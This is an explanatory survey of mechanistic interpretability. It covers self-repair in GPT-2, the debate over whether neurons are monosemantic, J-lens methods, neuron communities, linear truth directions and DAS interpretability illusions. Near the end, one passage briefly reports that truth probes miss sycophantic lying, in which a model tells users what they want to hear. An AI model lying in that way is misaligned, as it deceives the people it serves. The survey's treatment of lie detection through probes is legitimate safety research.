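The main evidence comes from one task and one answer token, and the proportion of counterweights depends on how the units were chosen. In a further test on the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

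### Removing a circuit to find its backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses the problem of finding backups that are nearly inactive in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly inactive backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone, so any score based only on these measurements will be the same for both.

Their solution is to measure each candidate u twice, before and after removing a primary set of units P:

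score(u) = size of u's effect with P ablated − size of u's effect with P intact

Size here means the squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. In the example with A as the primary head, ablating B has no effect while A is intact but removes the entire logit difference once A is ablated, so B gets a high score. An irrelevant head scores 0, and so does a head that is equally important in both conditions. The method needs only two runs per candidate for each prompt, plus two shared runs. It does not have to test each combination of units, because the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of its interactions with the primary set, including those involving three or more units.

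Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model and 76.7% for the best score from the damaged model alone. When they instead removed control sets of three heads that did similar damage, the known backups ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. Holding the normalisation factor fixed raised the 94.1% figure to 98.3%.

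After the name movers were removed, freezing the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the known backups. Adding the same eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness score, which compares how the circuit and the whole model respond to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the heads selected by a simpler ranking reduced the score to 0.18, but ablating those heads matched the effect of ablating the known backups less closely.

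The method gives weaker results outside this circuit. Across 12 tests on four types of head, its scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads it selected completed circuits better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next strongest induction heads in only five. The researcher also has to know the primary set before starting.

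### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

Both papers find that compensation is specific to the missing signal and that normalisation is not its main cause. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contributed more when more of the name movers were removed. This fits a proportional response, but removing whole heads gives too few steps to rule out an all-or-nothing response.

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until an ablation activates them, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a coupling that operates even when nothing has been removed. The backups' direct effect of 0.57 in the intact GPT-2 small counts against complete dormancy. The rise to 1.68 after ablation is also compatible with a counterweight, because γ can be negative while the unit's total contribution is positive.

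The proof about inactive backups is consistent with the finding that weights predict compensation. The proof covers measurements of each unit by itself, whereas weight alignment is a relation between two units. The proof also shows only that such a backup is possible, not that trained models contain one.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that one mechanism may not explain every case. In Pythia models, they removed the ablated heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads responded by subtracting less, as expected if they are directly coupled to the ablated heads. Backup heads responded to the full ablation but hardly at all when they lost only this direct input, so they seem to react to wider changes in the model. Their response could still be proportional to the missing signal, but the loss of direct input does not explain it.

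### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly turns off activations and so favors models that tolerate missing parts. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would also favor robust models.

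Rushing and Nanda discuss the different possibility that each layer improves on the current guess. If one head fails to move the name, the name still needs moving, and a later head can move it. As evidence, they report that backup name movers start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when its own output is added to its input, as if the task were already done. However, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, and some circuits depend on specialised steps that later layers cannot easily repeat.

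Much of the repair may be a by-product of normalisation and copy suppression, which serve other purposes in the intact model. Copy suppression, for example, reduces overconfident predictions. Removing head 10.7's direct effect was enough to make GPT-2 small underconfident overall. The by-product explanation accounts well for rescaling and reduced suppression, but less well for heads that begin copying the right name.

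Models can also become robust in other ways without being trained to. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences and found that the models could often continue corrupted sequences correctly. Garg and Beck treat this as a separate problem from repair after an internal ablation.

### What happens to importance rankings

Self-repair makes rankings by direct effect differ from rankings by ablation. In the Chinchilla model, the two measures were poorly correlated except in layers near the end. Direct effect counts a layer's full contribution even when later MLPs partly erase it, while ablation underestimates the contribution of a layer that others can replace.

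Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair after a head is removed often does little harm to circuit discovery, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and still rank near the top. Borderline heads are more likely to be missed. But the name movers were central to their circuit, and removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%. One precaution is to measure again after each removal. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Voita and colleagues did this in 2019 when they pruned heads from a translation model.

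Different neurons do the repairing on different prompts, so averaging over prompts can change how neurons rank. A neuron that erases a signal may also appear harmful in the intact model, although its effect depends on the signal it opposes. The ranking of directions can change with the size of the ablation, so a study should report how far each ablation moved the activation compared with its natural range. None of these experiments ablated dictionary features, but removing a feature also changes the residual stream, so later components and the normalisation factor can respond in the same ways.

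## Individual neurons and the dispute over mixed meanings

An ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing what it responds to. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons in language models responded to too many unrelated things to be worth describing, so they turned to units that a second model learns. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the evidence that led researchers away from neurons.

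### Why researchers left neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, and that neurons in later layers could recover it.

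Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

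Some concepts had no neuron of their own. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most strongly. They found only one such neuron, and only one of its 20 examples contained Arabic. Yet a sparse autoencoder trained on the same neurons had a feature whose strong activations were almost all on Arabic script.

In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work of describing neurons. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked it to describe the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by how accurate these predictions were. Cammarata, who started the project, reports that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

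The leading explanation for these results was superposition, in which a model represents unrelated concepts as overlapping directions that share neurons. Under this explanation, better descriptions of the neurons would not separate the concepts, so researchers tried to recover the directions instead.

Bricken and colleagues also found that superposition is not the only possible cause. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still had mixed responses. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, that determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict that token with certainty but must spread its prediction over three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for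 both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from. The average losses are

on for A only: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

on for A or B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

### What a gated neuron computes

Each neuron in GPT-2 has one vector of input weights. Most newer models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, use gated neurons, which have two:

a = σ(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

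Here x is the residual stream after normalisation. The function σ is often SiLU, defined as g / (1 + e^(−g)), which leaves large positive values of g almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. The gate is therefore open when g is well above zero, and u then determines the sign of the activation. The neuron adds a × w_down to the residual stream, so it can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector.

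| g | u | σ(g) | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | Adds a large multiple of w_down |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | Subtracts a large multiple |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 | Subtracts a small multiple |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 | Adds a small multiple |

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four combinations of signs can have quite different functions, so a researcher who looks only at positive activations will miss some of what a neuron does.

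When the gate is wide open, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is close to

g × u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

A large positive activation therefore comes from inputs along w_gate + w_up, and a large negative one from inputs along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are roughly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can come from unrelated inputs. For this reason, they treat each neuron as two units, which Cammarata calls poles. An audit that ignored the signs could classify a neuron as polysemantic even if each pole had a single meaning.

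A neuron's output vector is often related to what the neuron detects. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares neurons' input and output weights in 12 language models. In the early and middle layers, many neurons detect a direction and add more of it to the residual stream. Later layers have more neurons that detect a direction and remove it, much like the erasure neurons that cause some self-repair.

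### Four meanings of "interpretable"

The dispute combines four claims:

- Each pole of a neuron responds to one kind of input.
- Each neuron adds one concept to the residual stream.
- The model needs only a few neurons to process any one token.
- A short description predicts when a neuron fires.

A neuron can satisfy some of these and fail others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have little in common, but it adds the same concept both times. John does not appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires.

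### What makes a neuron fire

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. One neuron activates most strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines, which an auditor can count as one topic or several. The percentages also depend on the tools. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations looked unrelated because the tool examined only the preceding text, when the neuron often fired just before the word "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures,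 counting only strong activations.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning broadens during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, concepts share a neuron only to save space, so there is no reason to expect them to be related.

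Cammarata now also interprets the older evidence from InceptionV1 differently. No later neuron seems to use the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored "car". In retrained versions with better architectures but the same size and training data, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

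Broader concepts might explain part of the 2023 result too. The neuron most correlated with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, which could count as one coarse concept. Bricken and colleagues interpreted this mixture as superposition, since different languages rarely occur together and so interfere little. The citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text that activated another neuron are harder to group under one concept.

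The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have become, because the model, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all changed between the two studies, and Cammarata counts each sign separately.

To test the effect of weak activations in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily a judge could tell one unit's activating passages from another's. With only the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With passages from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse, and their weaker activations formed several coherent clusters. Neurons in the same model can therefore look monosemantic or polysemantic, depending on whether weak activations are included.

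Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons exert most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a causal reason to give strong activations more weight. This study is the technical companion to the essay by Cammarata, who also co-authored the study.

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's meanings by the circuits it takes part in. They trace which earlier components made the neuron fire and which later ones used its output, then group similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that was far more important causally than the rest. Two passages on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. This makes the test more relevant to computation than a comparison of topics, but it also makes it easier for a neuron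 like the one for "John" to count as having a single meaning. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

Even if every neuron had one meaning, many concepts could still lack a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons separated text with the phrase from other text with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly, the neuron was almost never responding to the target phrase. Transcoder features responded to the target phrase 75.6% of the time in the same test. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model with many more neurons, did so 20.1% of the time.

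### The effect of routing

Gemma 4 26B A4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, are both mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An expert's neurons therefore process only the tokens the router sends it. If the router sent mostly legal terms to one expert, that expert's neurons might look specialised in law even if they would have responded to many other words.

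The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested for this effect in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by measuring whether a neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, the group then sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests much of the apparent specialisation comes from sorting the tokens.

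The group has not yet repeated this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Routing also cannot explain Cammarata's 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, because that model has no separate experts.

### What a neuron adds

Since a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, a researcher can try to interpret the vector directly. The simplest way is to take its dot product with each vocabulary vector, as in the logit lens. This can mislead for neurons in early layers, because later layers transform what the neuron added.

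The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, takes the average effect of those later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation step by step:

1. Make a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer changes in response.
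2. Average these responses over many prompts and token positions. The result is a matrix J, which converts a change at the chosen layer into its typical effect at the final layer.
3. Multiply by the vocabulary vectors to find which tokens the change promotes.

For a neuron with output vector w, the score of token t is

score(t) = vₜ · (Jw)

where vₜ is the vocabulary vector for t. For a negative activation, the score has the opposite sign. Suppose w is (1, 0) and the vector for "John" is (0, 2). Their dot product is 0, so the neuron seems unrelated to "John". If later layers typically turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), the J-lens score is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, which reveals the connection.

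Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy measurements to the average used for J. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. The J++ lens still uses one fixed matrix per layer, so it cannot adapt to how later layers behave on a particular prompt.

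Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what neurons contribute to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence of a single meaning only in what a neuron outputs, since the same neuron may fire in unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron does. The J-lens also describes contributions in tokens, so it may miss effects that no word captures.

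They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Belrose and colleagues had attributed the logit lens's failures partly to changes in how layers represent the same feature. Both findings can hold if the changes are gradual, or if neurons' outputs change less than the rest of the residual stream does.

Facts usually depended on many neurons, as the earlier results on redundancy would suggest, so Shone and Dunlap had to change many at once before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use neurons to detect harmful text and audit models.

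### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues ranked neurons by activation strength and set the weakest to zero. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the strongest 320 and zeroing the other 92.2% raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They left intact the shared expert, which processes every token.

inneratom-ai turned the test around by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. The group tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same full MLP in each layer, and six had experts.

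In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number needed still rose, because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million.

| Family | Model sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
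| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The result also depends on whether the shared expert's neurons are counted. If they are, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original procedure. If the researcher instead ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit, which is above the original 7.8% but still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

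Comparing model sizes is difficult partly because larger models start with a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 from a loss of 3, but only 0.058 from a loss of 2. The larger model therefore has to meet a stricter absolute limit, which may account for some of the extra neurons.

The rising number of active neurons makes the whole computation harder to explain, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. Each of those neurons could still have one clear meaning, and a single behaviour may depend on far fewer of them than the full prediction does.

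The count also depends on how the researcher repairs the model after removing neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B substantially changed the model's predictions. After they trained a linear correction for the MLP's reduced output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those from transcoders. The correction makes sparse neurons a better replacement for the MLP, but the result is no longer the original model with some neurons removed.

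### What a description predicts

Instead of asking for one description from a list of examples, as Bills and colleagues did, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron before describing it. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
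- A model predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers inserted these predictions in place of the real values. In the range of strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured as a share of the damage that could be restored.
- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most demanding of these, because it depends on how well the predicted activations can replace the real ones. If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible restoration would remove 0.08 of that increase, a score of 73% means recovering about 0.058.

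Random text makes detection easier, since most of it is unrelated to the neuron's topic. The 95% figure would also mean many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 1,000 passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50, though the neuron fires in only one. A harder test would use passages that closely match the description but do not activate the neuron.

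testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which prompts the researchers chose. A safety researcher wants to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description based on ordinary text may fail. testingthewaters suggests testing invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, random words, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and glitch tokens, which are tokens that trigger strange behaviour. The post also proposes a basic standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

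The texts that Tigges and colleagues generated partly answer this objection, because they go beyond the neurons' recorded activations. But the model wrote them to fit the descriptions, so they show that the described inputs activate the neurons without ruling out other inputs that the descriptions omit. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### From labelled neurons to complex behaviour

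Even a good description of every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Researchers have found circuits made up of small numbers of neurons, and Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can be as sparse a basis for these circuits as SAE features. Such studies usually begin with a behaviour the researcher has already chosen.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours first. They estimated which neurons influenced the next token on 10 million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, connected neurons that were often influential together, and divided the resulting network into communities. They then tested each community on new prompts by ablating neurons at the last token. A community explained a set of layers on a prompt if it met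 three conditions:

- Ablating the community changed the prediction considerably (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that are influential on most kinds of text, changed it little (at most 0.2).
- Ablating the community and the others together changed it considerably (at least 0.7), so the layers mattered in the first place.

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", ablating these neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six neurons and four generally active ones, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

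The six neurons are redundant. Ablating any one did almost no damage, but ablating several began to disrupt the prediction. Ablating all six did more damage than ablating nearly everything in their layers, which produced a median divergence of 3.15. Without these six, the other neurons may push the prediction towards words that do not fit after "an".

Thousands of other communities passed the tests on some prompts. They close parentheses, choose between "is" and "are" after "there", or copy a file name from earlier in the text. One group of 42 neurons supports multiplication. Ablating it changed the model's top answer to "799 = 17 ×" from 47 to 43, so the calculation depends on these neurons, but learning the steps that lead to 47 would require further experiments.

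Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. These explanations cover only the MLPs in the layers tested, since Shilov and colleagues left attention and the remaining layers intact. Most communities were small and spanned two or three layers, and they often handled single tokens or common phrases. The unexplained prompts may involve computations that need many neurons, or communities that the search failed to find.

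## Linear directions and subspaces

A concept with no neuron of its own may still have a direction. The idea that directions represent concepts predates transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors roughly followed an arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". The pattern was less general than it first seemed. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a broader one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

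The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to the activations of whole networks. In its strong version, every feature a network uses has a direction, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak version, that some features have directions, is almost impossible to refute because any exception might not be one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

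### Reading and writing

Lee and colleagues make the hypothesis testable by tying it to one model, one place in the model, one feature and one set of inputs. They then separate two claims. The reading form says that a linear function of the activation h(x) recovers the feature y(x):

E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

For a feature with two values, such as whether a statement is true, W is a single vector w. The condition might be that the sign of w · h + b mislabels at most 5% of statements.

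The writing form is the claim that the model uses this information. If a researcher edits h along the direction, the output should change as it would if the feature had changed. After such an edit, a model that classified "Paris is in France" as true should classify it as false.

The best vector for reading a concept can differ from the best vector for writing it. Suppose truth adds t × (1, 0) to the residual stream, and an unrelated concept, familiarity, adds f × (1, 1). The activation is then h = (t + f, f). The vector (1, −1) reads truth, because its dot product with h is (t + f) − f = t. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises truth by 2 and lowers familiarity by 1. To raise truth alone, the researcher has to add a multiple of (1, 0).

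Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved how the two forms are related at a model's last layer. A token's logit is h · v, where v is its vocabulary vector, so

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (v_queen − v_king)

If the vector differences for all male–female word pairs point along one direction r, then r is the reading vector for gender. A writing vector for gender must have a positive dot product with r and a dot product of zero with the reading vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues define an alternative measure of angles, the causal inner product, that converts reading vectors into writing vectors.

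These proofs need pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. The proofs also cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions near the middle. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for truthfulness and five other properties worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

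### Three ways to find a truth direction

A search for a truth direction usually starts with labelled statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The researcher runs the model on each one and records the residual stream at the end of the statement.

The simplest method is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose the averages are (5, 5) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of length 1 is d = (0.6, 0.8). The true average has the value 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along d, and the false average has the value 2. To project the direction out, the researcher computes

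h′ = h − (d · h)d

true: (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

false: (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The averages are now identical, although individual statements may still differ in other ways. Steering adds a fixed amount of the same direction. For example, adding 5d to the false average gives the true one. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that this method, which it calls mass-mean probing, identified truth directions better than other linear probes. It concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

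A second method is to train a probe, often a logistic regression:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b to predict the labels, so w is a reading vector. In the familiarity example, a probe would learn (1, −1), while the difference of means would give (1, 0) if true and false statements were equally familiar. A probe also relies on accidental correlations in its training data. Park and colleagues note that a probe for French could partly learn to detect texts about men if the French texts were mostly about men.

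The third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for a direction by changing the model's behaviour. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. The researcher first states a hypothesis about what the model computes, which predicts how the output should change if one variable took its value from another prompt. DAS then rotates the activations of a base prompt and a source prompt, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

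h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source]

Here R is the rotation and Π selects the coordinates to swap. Training adjusts R so that the model gives the predicted answer as often as possible. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to

h′ = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base)d

Replacing the true average's value along d with the false average's value gives (5, 5) + (2 − 7)d = (2, 1). The researcher chooses the number of coordinates in advance, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it. Allowing only rotations limits what the search can fit, whereas an unrestricted nonlinear mapping could make almost any hypothesis succeed.

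### What a probe's accuracy proves

A tiny network shows how a probe can be perfectly accurate about information that the model ignores. It comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* From an input x, the network computes three hidden values and an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can decode x from h₁ without error, even though changing h₁ never changes the output. Probe accuracy is therefore evidence only that a concept is decodable, as Joshi and colleagues stress. Searches based on probes can thus return many false positives.

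Control tasks also help test whether the probe has learned the answers itself. The researcher assigns labels at random, for instance one to each city, and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe scores 95% on truth and 90% on the random labels, most of its success could be memorisation. A score of 55% on the random labels would make the truth result more convincing. Barez and colleagues discuss this comparison as selectivity. But h₁ would still pass any control task, because the information is there.

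Testing a probe on new kinds of statement can reveal that it detects the wrong concept. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones, measuring AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would make this mistake on "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

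Only an intervention can test whether a model uses a direction. If projecting out the truth direction stops a model from telling true statements from false ones, while removing an equally large component along a random direction does not, the model probably uses the truth direction, at least on the prompts tested. If the projection has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or compensate for the removal.

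Interventions suggest that models represent truth along several directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one domain worked well on most other domains but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains performed well, so a general direction exists. The study selectively erased directions to separate general ones from those that served only one domain or a few related domains. The angle between two probes, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would work on the other's domain (R² = 0.98).

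The domain-specific directions steered the models more effectively than the general ones. Detecting falsehood in many settings may therefore require a different direction from changing a particular behaviour. The question of whether one direction is enough also arises for refusals of harmful requests, which researchers first attributed to a single direction.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

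A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping the value along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the model does not normally use that direction. It takes two ingredients:

- a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but cannot affect the output
- a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts

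Swapping activations between prompts along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect, but swapping along their sum does, because the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction also moves the activation along the dormant one.

In the tiny network, h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant, and the signal travels through h₃. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines h₁ and h₂. A swap along it gives

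(1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though h₃, the only value that normally carries the signal, has not changed.

MLPs offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's second matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues tested the layer 8 MLP on the name-completion task. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carried the S-inhibition heads' position signal, first in the MLP and then in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how far each swap reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred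 the wrong name on average, which was the intended effect.

| Swapped activation | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests, where its "connected part" is the part that the name movers' queries can read. Its cosine similarity to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. An illusion is less likely in the residual stream because everything passed on at that token position goes through it.

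Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the illusion does not depend on what the MLP has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs between two communicating components.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them, and the same geometry may explain why. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite scores all fell below 0.001, so an edit can apparently work by activating a dormant pathway.

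### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that directions with a disconnected part reflect how the network distributes information. Activations naturally vary along both connected and disconnected directions, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

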